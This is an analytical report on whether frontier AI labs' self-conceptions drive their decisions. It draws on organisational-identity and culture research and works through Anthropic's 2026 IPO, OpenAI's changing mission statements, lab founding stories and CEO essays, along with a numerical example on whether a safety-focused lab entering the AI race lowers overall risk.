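# How AI labs see themselves, and whether it shapes their decisions

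## What are organisational identity and culture, and which AI labs are at issue?

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have long held that these labs differ from ordinary technology firms, and often that their own lab in particular ought to be building powerful AI. Such beliefs about what an organisation is and what sets it apart make up its self-conception. People inside and outside the labs disagree about how much these beliefs matter. Some think they explain decisions about safety, product releases and governance that a purely profit-seeking company would not make. Others think that money, competition and technology drive the labs' decisions, and that the labs use the beliefs to explain those decisions afterwards.

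Anthropic's sale of shares to the public shows how hard it can be to tell which side is right. The company began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US regulator before selling shares, describes the unusual rules it operates under. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. On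 most other matters, a single share belonging to a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote but no claim on profits.

All this may reflect conviction. Founders who cared only about money would have had little reason to let trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, and Anthropic presents its legal form as part of its commitment to AI safety.

One can also read it as a business decision. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company had committed to spend about $637 billion on computing, with minimum payments due however little of the capacity it uses. But many of its customers pay by usage and make no multi-year commitments. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and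 competitors. A company in that position has an obvious reason to raise as much money as it can while investors are eager. As for the special share, the founders of Google and Facebook also kept control of their companies through shares with extra votes, for reasons unrelated to fear of AI.

The details do not settle the matter. Anthropic was not short of money, with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though that sum is small beside its commitments. The voting rules did not visibly cost it much either, since the shares opened 34% above the offer price and were still up about 14% that afternoon. When a company gives up little by acting on a belief, the action is weak evidence that it holds the belief. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, argued in his close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company wants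 to claim a big mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it plays down what it would give up for safety. He also noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the arrangement restrains outside shareholders much more than the founders, as one would expect whether the founders were guarding a mission or their own control.

The question is whether Anthropic's leaders would have chosen differently if they had thought of their company as an ordinary one. The same question applies when any of the labs delays a model, weakens a safety rule or refuses a contract. Answering it requires some terms from the study of organisations.

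### Organisational identity

Organisational identity is the scholarly term for members' shared answer to the question "who are we?" *Organizational identity* (Albert and Whetten, 1985) defines it as what is central, enduring and distinctive about an organisation, and most later work starts from that definition. For example, if Anthropic's staff agreed that their company exists to make advanced AI safe, that it always has, and that its rivals exist for other reasons, that belief would be part of Anthropic's identity, even if it were false or nobody acted on it.

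Foreman and Whetten, in *The Identity Paradox and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity*, trace the question of organisational identity back to the philosopher George Herbert Mead's "Who am I?" They apply to organisations a tension that psychologists find in individuals, who want both to belong and to stand out. An organisation has to be recognisable as a certain kind of thing (a hospital, say) and as a particular one (the only locally owned public hospital in the region). Foreman and Whetten add that it must also resemble its own past in some ways and differ from it in others. They argue that the 1985 definition covers only two of these four comparisons, with "distinctive" covering difference from others and "enduring" covering sameness over time. It leaves out similarity to others and difference from one's former self.

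The omissions matter for AI labs. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic wants to be both a company with a great mission and a normal company. Foreman and Whetten argue that every organisation wants something similar, because investors, customers and regulators need to recognise what they are dealing with. Presenting itself as both is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is insincere, though it may be objectionable for other reasons.

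Scholars have disagreed most about "enduring". Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, argued that identity is fairly fluid, because it and the organisation's image keep influencing each other, and that this instability helps organisations to change. If they are right, a belief can look like the cause of a decision when it is partly the result. Leaders who want to do something new can revise their account of who they are until the new thing fits, and they may do so sincerely, keeping the old words but changing what they take them to mean. To show that a lab's self-conception shaped a decision, one therefore has to know what its members believed beforehand, as well as whether the decision agrees with their self-conception at the time.

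The concept also has a reputation for vagueness. Foreman and Whetten concede that some critics think it too broad to be useful in research, and *The Identity Conundrum and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity* (2021) still attributed the field's uneven progress largely to a lack of clarity about the term. The practical remedy is to compare particular beliefs that a lab's members have stated with particular decisions, rather than try to define the identity of the lab as a whole.

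### Organisational culture

Organisational culture is wider than organisational identity. It consists of the shared assumptions, values and habits by which members decide what is normal and right. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided it into three levels by how visible each is to an observer.

He called the surface level artifacts, meaning everything a visitor can see or hear, from the office layout and the way people dress to the stories they tell. Charters, organisation charts and published lists of values also belong at this level. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example of pyramids, which the Egyptians built as tombs and the Maya built as both temples and tombs. An observer could not learn this difference from the stones alone. The second level consists of the beliefs and values that members profess. Some of these match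 what people do, while others are rationalisations or hopes. Schein reports that Hewlett-Packard publicly prized teamwork and consensus, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. The deepest level consists of basic assumptions, which members no longer notice or debate and which influence behaviour the most.

A frontier safety framework, which is a lab's published rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, can illustrate all three. The document is an artifact. Its principle that a lab shouldn't release a model with a dangerous capability until protections against misuse are in place is a professed value. The assumption shows when a launch date is near, a rival has just released something and one safety test is unfinished. If everyone takes it for granted that the test will be finished first, the value has become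 an assumption. If someone has to argue for finishing it and usually loses, the lab is working from a different assumption, which an outsider may not be able to learn from the framework.

Schein also described how one person's belief becomes a shared assumption. In a young company with falling sales, a manager says the company should advertise more. Everyone else treats this as her opinion. If they try it and it keeps working, they come to share the belief and eventually forget that anyone doubted it. Some beliefs can't be tested this way, including moral beliefs and many beliefs about strategy. Members can only confirm these for one another, and the beliefs last because they reduce uncertainty and give comfort, even if they have no connection with results. A good part of what the labs believe about themselves looks like this second kind. Nobody can rerun the last ten years without a given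 lab to see whether the world would have been safer. Even enthusiastic agreement among a lab's staff is therefore little evidence that such a belief is correct, though it may be quite good evidence that the belief strongly influences them.

Members of a new group also bring assumptions from their schooling, their professions and earlier groups. For several labs, one of these earlier groups was effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of them rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity.

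Identity and culture overlap, since culture, as Schein has it, gives members a sense of who they are. But an organisation can have a common identity without a culture in which people make decisions the same way. This seems to have happened at Google DeepMind. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind, which had its roots in London, with Google Brain, which was based at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The merged lab had one name and one public account of its purpose, which its website gives as "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Yet its researchers went on working on two continents. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, cites insiders who say this complicated decisions and frustrated people at both sites. In 2026 Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View, in charge of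 AI research and operations, and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up daily management to become chairman.

An employee could convey the lab's identity by quoting its website, but to convey its culture she would have to explain who can delay a release of Gemini (the lab's main model), how much evidence a worried researcher needs, and what colleagues think of researchers who speak up.

### Driver, limit, justification

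A belief can relate to a decision in three ways. It is a driver when it causes the decision, a limit when it rules out options that leaders would otherwise have considered, and a justification when leaders use it to defend a choice they made for other reasons.

Anthropic's listing could be an example of any of the three. The founders' belief in their mission was a driver if they set up the trust because they think ordinary shareholders should not control advanced AI. It was a limit if they listed to raise money, as any company might, but never considered letting the buyers elect the whole board. It was a justification if they wanted capital and control and afterwards explained their decision in terms of safety.

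To tell whether a belief is a driver, a limit or a justification, we can ask what would change if the lab didn't hold it. If the belief is a driver, the decision would change. If it is a limit, the lab would have more options, but the decision would change only if one of the new options were better than the one it chose. If it is a justification, the lab would make the same decision and explain it differently in public. Even a sincere belief can be only a justification. Leaders can believe every word of their mission and still do exactly what a cynic would have done in their place, because for the moment the mission and financial interest favour the same choices.

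The three also leave different traces. Justifications fill public documents, because much of the purpose of those documents is to defend decisions. Limits leave almost no trace. Schein observed that where a basic assumption is strong, members find behaviour on any other basis inconceivable. They therefore don't propose alternatives, and there is nothing to record. Drivers are easiest to see where leaders gave up revenue, speed or a powerful customer for the sake of a belief. A reader who relied on mission statements and blog posts would see mostly justification, and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing else.

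A belief can also start as a rationalisation and later become a reason. MIT Sloan, summarising Schein, allows for both when it describes values as "the reasons and/or rationalizations" for what members do. For example, a lab may first talk about safety to defend a choice it has already made. If it then hires people who took the talk seriously, they may stop it from doing certain things some years later.

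### The labs

Seven organisations recur in this report. Several say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though their definitions differ. Otherwise they differ widely, and they are changing fast. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By August, OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly double its late-2025 level, according to a Bloomberg report that appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and more than five times as many 21 months later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). More than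 four in five of its staff had therefore joined in that time, and they may not see the company as its founders do.

| Lab | Founded | Owner or legal form | Size, where known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit foundation | Annualised revenue above $40 billion in August 2026, per 凤凰网 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since November 2026 | About 5,300 staff in September 2026, per EconoTimes |
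| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; merger with Google Brain in 2023 | Division of Alphabet's Google | Google's planned capital spending for 2026: up to $205 billion, per The Straits Times |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook; AI research lab since 2013 | Public company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | – |
| xAI | 2023 | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, per CBS News |
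| DeepSeek | 2023 | Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | – |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Chinese start-up | – |

The sizes are not comparable, but the ownership column is relevant because the leaders of a division can act on their beliefs only as far as the parent company lets them. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has described himself as deeply involved with Gemini, and told an audience in June 2026 that he likes to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and his team, The Straits Times reported. It may therefore be hard to tell whether a Google DeepMind decision reflects the lab's self-conception or Google's.

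Anthropic is close to the opposite case. Its founders still run it, hold a majority of the ordinary votes, and have written their purpose into its legal charter. If a lab's beliefs about its purpose drive decisions anywhere in the industry, they should do so at Anthropic. Evidence that even Anthropic mostly follows its commercial interest would therefore count heavily against the view that self-conception matters. But if conviction did prevail there, we could infer little about Meta or xAI.

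## What do AI labs believe sets them apart?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its purpose was to make sure that everyone benefits from AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous AI that does most economically valuable work better than people can. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to do this, because advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", whereas the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it, which only a lab of unusual character would do. OpenAI meant to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

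In its Charter, OpenAI promised to step aside and help a rival that shared its values and was close to building AGI first. Companies rarely make such promises. This one fits badly with the idea that OpenAI in particular must build AGI, and OpenAI accepted that, saying it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. But OpenAI would also judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, so it could have kept the literal terms of the promise without ever stepping aside.

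Claims about purpose, competence, character and legal structure are best considered separately, because outsiders can check some much more easily than others. Anyone can compare models' test results or read a certificate of incorporation. A purpose is harder to check, since a lab can describe almost any product as a step towards benefiting humanity. Character shows only when behaving well means giving something up, and a lab may go years without facing such a choice.

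### Purpose and competence

The labs sound most alike when they describe their purpose. OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, Google DeepMind wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic's legal purpose refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

Some labs have a more particular purpose. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which makes it sound more like a research institute than a company. Its leaders like to point to scientific results such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe, and says that its models should seek the truth above all. He has argued that this goal also makes AI safer, because an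 AI curious about the universe would want to keep humans around as an interesting part of it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that curiosity was his main motive for researching AGI, and that a commercial reason would be hard to find.

The labs also differ in how long their stated purposes last. OpenAI has revised its mission statement repeatedly (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Willison, a programmer and blogger, compared the versions year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026). For 2024, OpenAI cut a statement of several clauses to a single sentence and removed the mention of safety. Willison (2026) found only one change in Anthropic's incorporation documents up to 2024. The company's original purpose in 2021 was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and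 technological improvement", and this soon became humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic better fits the standard definition of organisational identity, which requires something enduring. But it is five years younger than OpenAI, and it chose a purpose so broad that it has had little need to revise it.

Claims about competence are easier to test. Anthropic makes an unusual one on its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, where it calls itself an AI safety and research company and describes safety as a systematic science. *Core views on AI safety*, its 2023 essay on its beliefs and strategy, gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and offers its published safety research as evidence. Other researchers can judge the quality of that work, but they can't tell from it whether safety is the company's main concern, because reliable models are also what its customers pay for.

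### Character and legal structure

OpenAI now gives less prominence to its promise to help a rival. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not repeat the promise, which is in OpenAI's Charter. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, though OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June. Altman also wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker commitment, because he did not specify what would trigger such cooperation or offer to stop competing. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) presented the five principles, rather than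 the Charter's, as the guide to its work.

Altman now cites a willingness to share as evidence of good character. In a blog post that Euronews quoted, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This moral position is coherent, but it is much more convenient for a company that sells access to AI than the old promise was, because OpenAI can act on it by finding more customers, while keeping the old promise could have put the company out of business.

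Anthropic's leaders make stronger claims about their company's character than anyone else in the industry. On the day of its stock market debut, Amodei said that an obsession with safety was in the company's "DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He told CNBC the same day that AI companies could now drive at 200 miles an hour, and that Anthropic had chosen to do perhaps 90 and use the rest to build its models properly. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he also called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". Anthropic is more self-critical in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. There it calls its position peculiar, because it is building a technology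 that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history, and adds that a wiser civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

Some people who share Anthropic's fears don't accept this description of its character. Nine days after the debut, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

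Meta and DeepSeek have mainly presented themselves as open. Both have published their models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run or modify a model on one's own computers. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg called open release the path forward for AI and good for the world. He also said Meta could afford it because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later, writing about "superintelligence", he said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. He gave safety as the reason, and stronger models may well be riskier to release. But they are also worth more to keep, so the change is equally consistent with openness having been a business strategy that Meta presented as a principle. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that open release was more a matter of culture than of commerce, and that it earned the company respect and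 attracted talent. Attracting talent is also a commercial benefit, especially for a Chinese start-up with much richer competitors.

Legal structure is the easiest of the four to check, so changes to it are the easiest to notice. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited both the company's promise to assist others and a cap on its shareholders' returns as ways of keeping its incentives sound. OpenAI has since given up the cap. Anthropic's listing documents call its capital and governance structure "novel", which is fair, given the trust and the founders' special share. According to the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the filing leaves the company "wiggle room".

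### The uniqueness paradox

People in many organisations believe that theirs is unlike any other, and they often tell a story to prove it. IBM employees used to tell one about Lucille Burger, a 22-year-old security supervisor who weighed 90 pounds and wore a uniform much too big for her. When Thomas Watson Jr., the company's intimidating chairman, arrived at her door with his entourage and the wrong colour of badge, she told him he could not come in. Someone hissed at her, asking if she knew who he was, but Watson raised his hand for silence and waited while one of his men fetched the right badge. *Storytelling*, a university textbook chapter, uses the incident to illustrate that everyone has to play by the rules, and adds that IBM loves the story.

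Other organisations tell much the same story. *Organizational Culture: Mapping the Terrain* (Martin, 2002) compares it with one from another company, where a woman on the assembly line told the president that he couldn't be there without safety glasses. He turned red, went to get them and complimented her on her guts. In a version from the cosmetics firm Revlon, a new receptionist told its head, Charles Revson, that he was not allowed to remove the sign-in sheet, and he fired her.

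To show that these are versions of one story, Martin reduces each to its script, meaning its essential roles and sequence of events. In this script, a powerful man does something that draws attention to his rank. He breaks a rule, and a subordinate whose job is to enforce it challenges him. He then either complies or doesn't, and may praise or punish her. Martin calls a point where versions can differ, such as the man's response, a script branch.

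In 1983 Martin and three colleagues used this kind of analysis to identify seven stories that recur in almost identical form across many kinds of organisations. One is the rule-breaking story. The others are about whether the big boss is human, whether the little person can rise to the top, whether an employee will be fired, whether the organisation will help an employee who has to move house, how the boss will react to mistakes, and how the organisation will react to obstacles. They called this the uniqueness paradox, because employees offer these stories as evidence that their organisation is unique.

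They suggested that these particular stories spread because they deal with tensions most employees feel, such as believing in equality while working in a hierarchy, or wanting security while knowing they could lose their jobs. The stories also let people think well of themselves. Someone who tells a flattering story about an employer shares in the credit, and someone who tells an unflattering one keeps some distance from the employer. The evidence is limited because researchers collected the versions they could find. It shows that the stories recur, but not how many organisations also have a story that no other organisation tells.

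Stories about different AI labs can follow the same script, in which a lab builds a powerful model, delays releasing it for fear of the consequences, and its leaders later pass judgement on the decision. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about the effects on society. Singh's profile *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders kept Claude from the public in 2022 because they feared starting a race, which OpenAI, their former company, then started with ChatGPT. A few examples matched by eye don't show how common such stories are.

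The two versions end differently. Altman now describes the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced but useful, because it led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing models in stages and learning from each release. That makes OpenAI's version a story about how the boss reacts to mistakes. Anthropic's is closer to the story about obstacles, since the company lost its lead to a rival and prospered regardless, and Singh writes that the founders have told investors they are prepared to make such a decision again. The two labs draw opposite lessons from nearly the same story, much as the rule-breaking story reflects well on IBM and badly on Revlon.

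DeepSeek has a story similar to that of the little person who rises. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that one of the lab's best-known technical advances, a way of reducing the memory its models need, began with a young researcher's personal interest, and that the company then built a team around the idea. The fit is looser because the story is about the success of the researcher's idea, rather than the researcher's own advancement.

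AI labs also have a founding story that is not among the seven, in which someone decides that the leading lab can't be trusted with AGI and sets up another that can. Each new lab presents itself as an exception, though the industry consists largely of labs that present themselves this way. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, Anthropic's were worried about OpenAI, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, was worried about both when he started xAI.

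The stories may still be true, including the one about Watson waiting for his badge. A belief that every lab holds could also influence every lab's decisions, but it can't explain why one lab releases a model and another keeps it back. Explaining that would require beliefs on which the labs differ, like the opposite lessons that OpenAI and Anthropic draw from holding back a model.

### Two essays by chief executives

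*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) looks for such similarities in what the labs' leaders write. It compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times longer). Both were published on the writers' personal websites and describe for a general audience how AI will transform the world. Barkett chose them because they share a genre and moment but come from competing firms with different cultures and attitudes to risk. Barkett read both closely, noting what each writer leaves out or takes for granted as well as what he argues, and found four rhetorical moves that appear in both.

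| Move | Altman | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-exemption: disowning the role of prophet, then playing it | Concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, then calls the upside tremendous | Criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees an end to most cancers and a doubled lifespan |
| Teleological naturalisation: presenting AGI as the next step in history | Goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an "Intelligence Age" | Describes liberal democracy as where humanity was already headed, with AI to speed the journey |
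| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting a problem in a way that changes nothing | Admits that jobs will change, then observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicts 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 |
| Implicit indispensability: making the firm necessary without presenting it as a business | Moves between "we" as humanity and "we" as the people building AI | Mentions Anthropic only twice, and never its competitors or revenue |

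Barkett argues that competitors have reasons to sound different, so when two of them argue in the same way, the similarity probably reflects the position they share. Both firms are developing a transformative technology under little regulation, with a great deal of money at stake and a public that doubts their motives. It helps firms in that position to describe a future that is coming anyway and that needs people like them to make it go well. Barkett even speaks of a compulsion that Amodei could not escape despite having diagnosed the problem himself.

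The likeness is real, and it appears in other documents. A year and a half before Amodei's essay, Anthropic conceded in its core views that its expectations for AI might sound grandiose, and that almost everyone who ever thought their work might be among the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so". It began the next sentence with "Nevertheless", exempting itself from that pattern.

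The argument that the essays are alike because the labs share a position is weaker. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the likeness, and leaves Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for future work. Without them, there is no example of a lab in a different position that writes differently. Choosing two essays of the same genre makes them easier to compare but also more alike, since anyone who sets out to describe a bright future will play down the obstacles. Amodei and Altman may also have learned to talk about AGI together at OpenAI, where Amodei was a senior researcher before he left to found Anthropic.

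The fourth move is also hard to test, because Barkett counts Amodei's silence about Anthropic as a subtler form of self-promotion, yet a critic would also have called it self-promotion if he had mentioned the company on every page. A better test is whether leaders always write this way, and they don't. In *Our principles*, Altman writes openly about OpenAI's modest revenue, its enormous purchases of computing power and the data centres it wants to build, and says that no lab can ensure a good future alone. He was writing company principles rather than a public essay, so genre seems to matter at least as much as position.

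Barkett studied the texts, not their readers, and does not claim that anyone found them persuasive. We also can't tell from the rhetoric whether Altman and Amodei believe what they write, because they would need much the same arguments if they were only trying to convince others.

### Counting words

A reading of only two texts may reflect what the reader wants to find. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied a larger set of 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of these, 424 were web articles and 30 were research publications that mentioned ethics. They counted key terms by computer and read the passages where "ethics" or a related word appeared.

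"Ethics" and related words appeared in only 16 of OpenAI's web articles, or 3.8%. The article that used them most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. In 2024 the web articles used "ethics" and related words 7 times, "risk" 386 times, and "safe" and its variants 687 times. Forms of "ethics" were more common in research publications, appearing in about 17% of the 180 that Wilfley and colleagues checked. Two of the three publications that used them most were joint work with outside authors. OpenAI seems to have used the word mainly with academics.

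They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary of safety and alignment, and they call the result ethics-washing, meaning the use of ethical talk as a cover for business as usual. Their counts only partly support the first claim. The word "ethics" did not appear in OpenAI's web articles from 2015 to 2018, and its use peaked, at a low level, in 2024. So at least on its website, OpenAI never had an ethical vocabulary to abandon. The counts support the charge of ethics-washing even less, because a company that hardly ever uses the word can't be using it as cover. OpenAI could be using "safety" that way, but showing this would require comparing what it wrote about safety with what it did.

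The raw numbers also need some care because they are yearly totals, which rise when OpenAI publishes more, whether or not it cares more. A word's meaning can also change. "Policy" appeared 143 times in web articles in 2017, far more often than "safe", but this had almost nothing to do with government. In reinforcement learning, which trains AI through trial and reward, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. Wilfley and colleagues noticed the change of meaning by looking at the phrases around the word.

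The answer depends on which documents one counts. The use of "safe" and its variants on OpenAI's website peaked in the same year for which OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement, so the two sources suggest opposite changes in its interest in safety. Word counts are good for showing what a lab chooses to emphasise to a given audience and for catching changes that an official history would play down, but they are nearly useless for determining whether a lab sincerely believes what it writes.

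### Why labs want to be both alike and different

A theory called optimal distinctiveness predicts much of this pattern, even if everyone is sincere. It grew out of the psychologist Marilynn Brewer's 1991 work on the tension between belonging and standing out, which Foreman and Whetten also describe. In *Optimal Distinctiveness*, Zhao and Glynn (2022) explain that an organisation gains legitimacy by resembling its peers and an advantage over competitors by differing from them. An earlier scholar advised organisations to be "as different as legitimately possible", and Zhao and Glynn compare this limit to a guardrail.

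Many firms manage this by conforming in one respect and differing in another. Zhao and Glynn cite research on family firms, which follow their industry's financial norms to compensate for investors' doubts about family control. Anthropic's listing seemed similar, since its governance was novel but it sold its shares on an ordinary exchange with Goldman Sachs among its banks. On its investor page, Anthropic put a line about securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks above its quarterly revenue of $17 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier.

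This theory offers a simpler explanation of why Altman's essay and Amodei's are alike. OpenAI and Anthropic need the trust of the same investors, governments and recruits, so one would expect them to share a basic account of why AGI matters and to compete over who is handling it best. The theory also explains why a claim to be different can stop setting an organisation apart. Zhao and Glynn suggest that once an unusual mixture of business and social purpose becomes common, people start to judge new organisations by it. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the beginning, xAI was one until 2024, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. That legal form no longer distinguishes an AI lab, so Anthropic has to point to its Long-Term Benefit Trust instead.

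Mixed identities can also cause trouble inside an organisation, and Zhao and Glynn distinguish two forms of it. In some organisations, different groups care about different sides of the identity. At the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, administrators looked after the money and musicians looked after the music. This avoided conflict until the administration refused tenure to six players who the musicians thought had earned it, and in 1996 the musicians went on strike. In other organisations, every member is supposed to care about both sides. Conflict there tends to leave members unsure what the organisation is, but they have more in common and can agree more easily.

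A lab that leaves safety to a separate team resembles the orchestra, and that team would probably fight openly with the people who ship products. Amodei's talk of a tension at the heart of the company suggests that Anthropic is not meant to separate safety in this way. If it doesn't, its staff should argue more about whether Anthropic is still the company they joined than about which team has more power.

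## Why do labs that fear AI think they should build it?

In October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its leaders had been giving this warning for years before they had shares to sell to the public, though companies also list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Elon Musk has made similar statements. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

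Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, give Anthropic's reasoning in one sentence. They call the company's position a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. This is the argument for taking part, and it has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway. If this lab doesn't build it, others will.
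2. Labs at the frontier shape the industry's norms, safety research and the law in ways that outsiders cannot.
3. This lab is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race by more than it helps.

The labs have stated some of these claims more openly than others. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". OpenAI appealed to the value of being at the frontier when it wrote in its Charter that advocacy would not be enough. Askell and colleagues add that revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. The labs usually only imply that they are more careful, through phrases such as "safety-focused labs".

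Anthropic also has a technical reason for wanting to be at the frontier. In its 2023 core views, it wrote that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also acknowledged that safety-motivated research could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it had to make every effort to prevent this.

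### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the premises depend on one another. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that without the new lab the chance of an AI catastrophe is r = 20%. If the lab enters, it has a chance q = 30% of leading the field, and its greater care then reduces the risk to c = 12%. Otherwise a rival leads. The extra competitor has made everyone hurry, so the risk in that case is r + d, where d is the risk added by a faster race. The total risk with the new lab is

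qc + (1 − q)(r + d)

and this is lower than r only if

q(r − c) > (1 − q)d.

Entering the race helps only if the benefit of the lab's care, multiplied by the chance that the lab is in front, exceeds the harm from the faster race (d), multiplied by the chance that a rival is in front. With a 30% chance of being in front and a benefit of 8 percentage points, the first product is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, so entering helps only if d is below 2.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.4 points.

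Now suppose that the lab overrates its own care, and that c is really 18%. The limit on d falls to about 0.9 points.

| Chance of leading (q) | Risk if the lab leads (c) | Entry helps only if d is below | Total risk if d is 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 12% | 3.4 points | 19.0% |
| 30% | 18% | 0.9 points | 20.8% |
| 50% | 12% | 8.0 points | 17.0% |
| 50% | 18% | 2.0 points | 20.0% |

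If the faster race adds two percentage points of risk, the founders in the first row think they are reducing the total from 20% to 19%. If the second row is correct, they are raising it to 20.8%. They could make this mistake even if they are honest and more careful than their rivals.

The third row shows why a lab that accepts the argument will want to win. Raising its chance of leading from 30% to 50% more than doubles the amount of extra racing it can justify. Raising that chance takes larger models, more customers and more money, which an ordinary ambitious company would also want. The table also makes the lab's case look stronger than it is, because it keeps c and d fixed as q rises. A lab that tries harder to lead will probably make its rivals hurry more and leave itself less time for precautions.

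The calculation so far leaves out any good influence the new lab has on its rivals. Suppose its example makes them safer by e points, so that the risk when they lead is r + d − e. If e is 3, d is 2 and the new lab leads 30% of the time with a risk of 18%, the total risk is 18.7%, and entering reduces the risk after all. Even a lab no more careful than its rivals would reduce the risk if e were larger than d, so a lab that doubts it is more careful than its rivals can still use its influence on them as a reason to enter.

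### The race to the top

Anthropic calls this effect a "race to the top". One of its company values is to start such a race on safety, so that developers have to compete to build the most secure and trustworthy systems. It adds that "the market agrees", meaning that customers want such systems too. If they do, rivals will copy the safety measures that attract customers, and governments may then require those measures of all developers.

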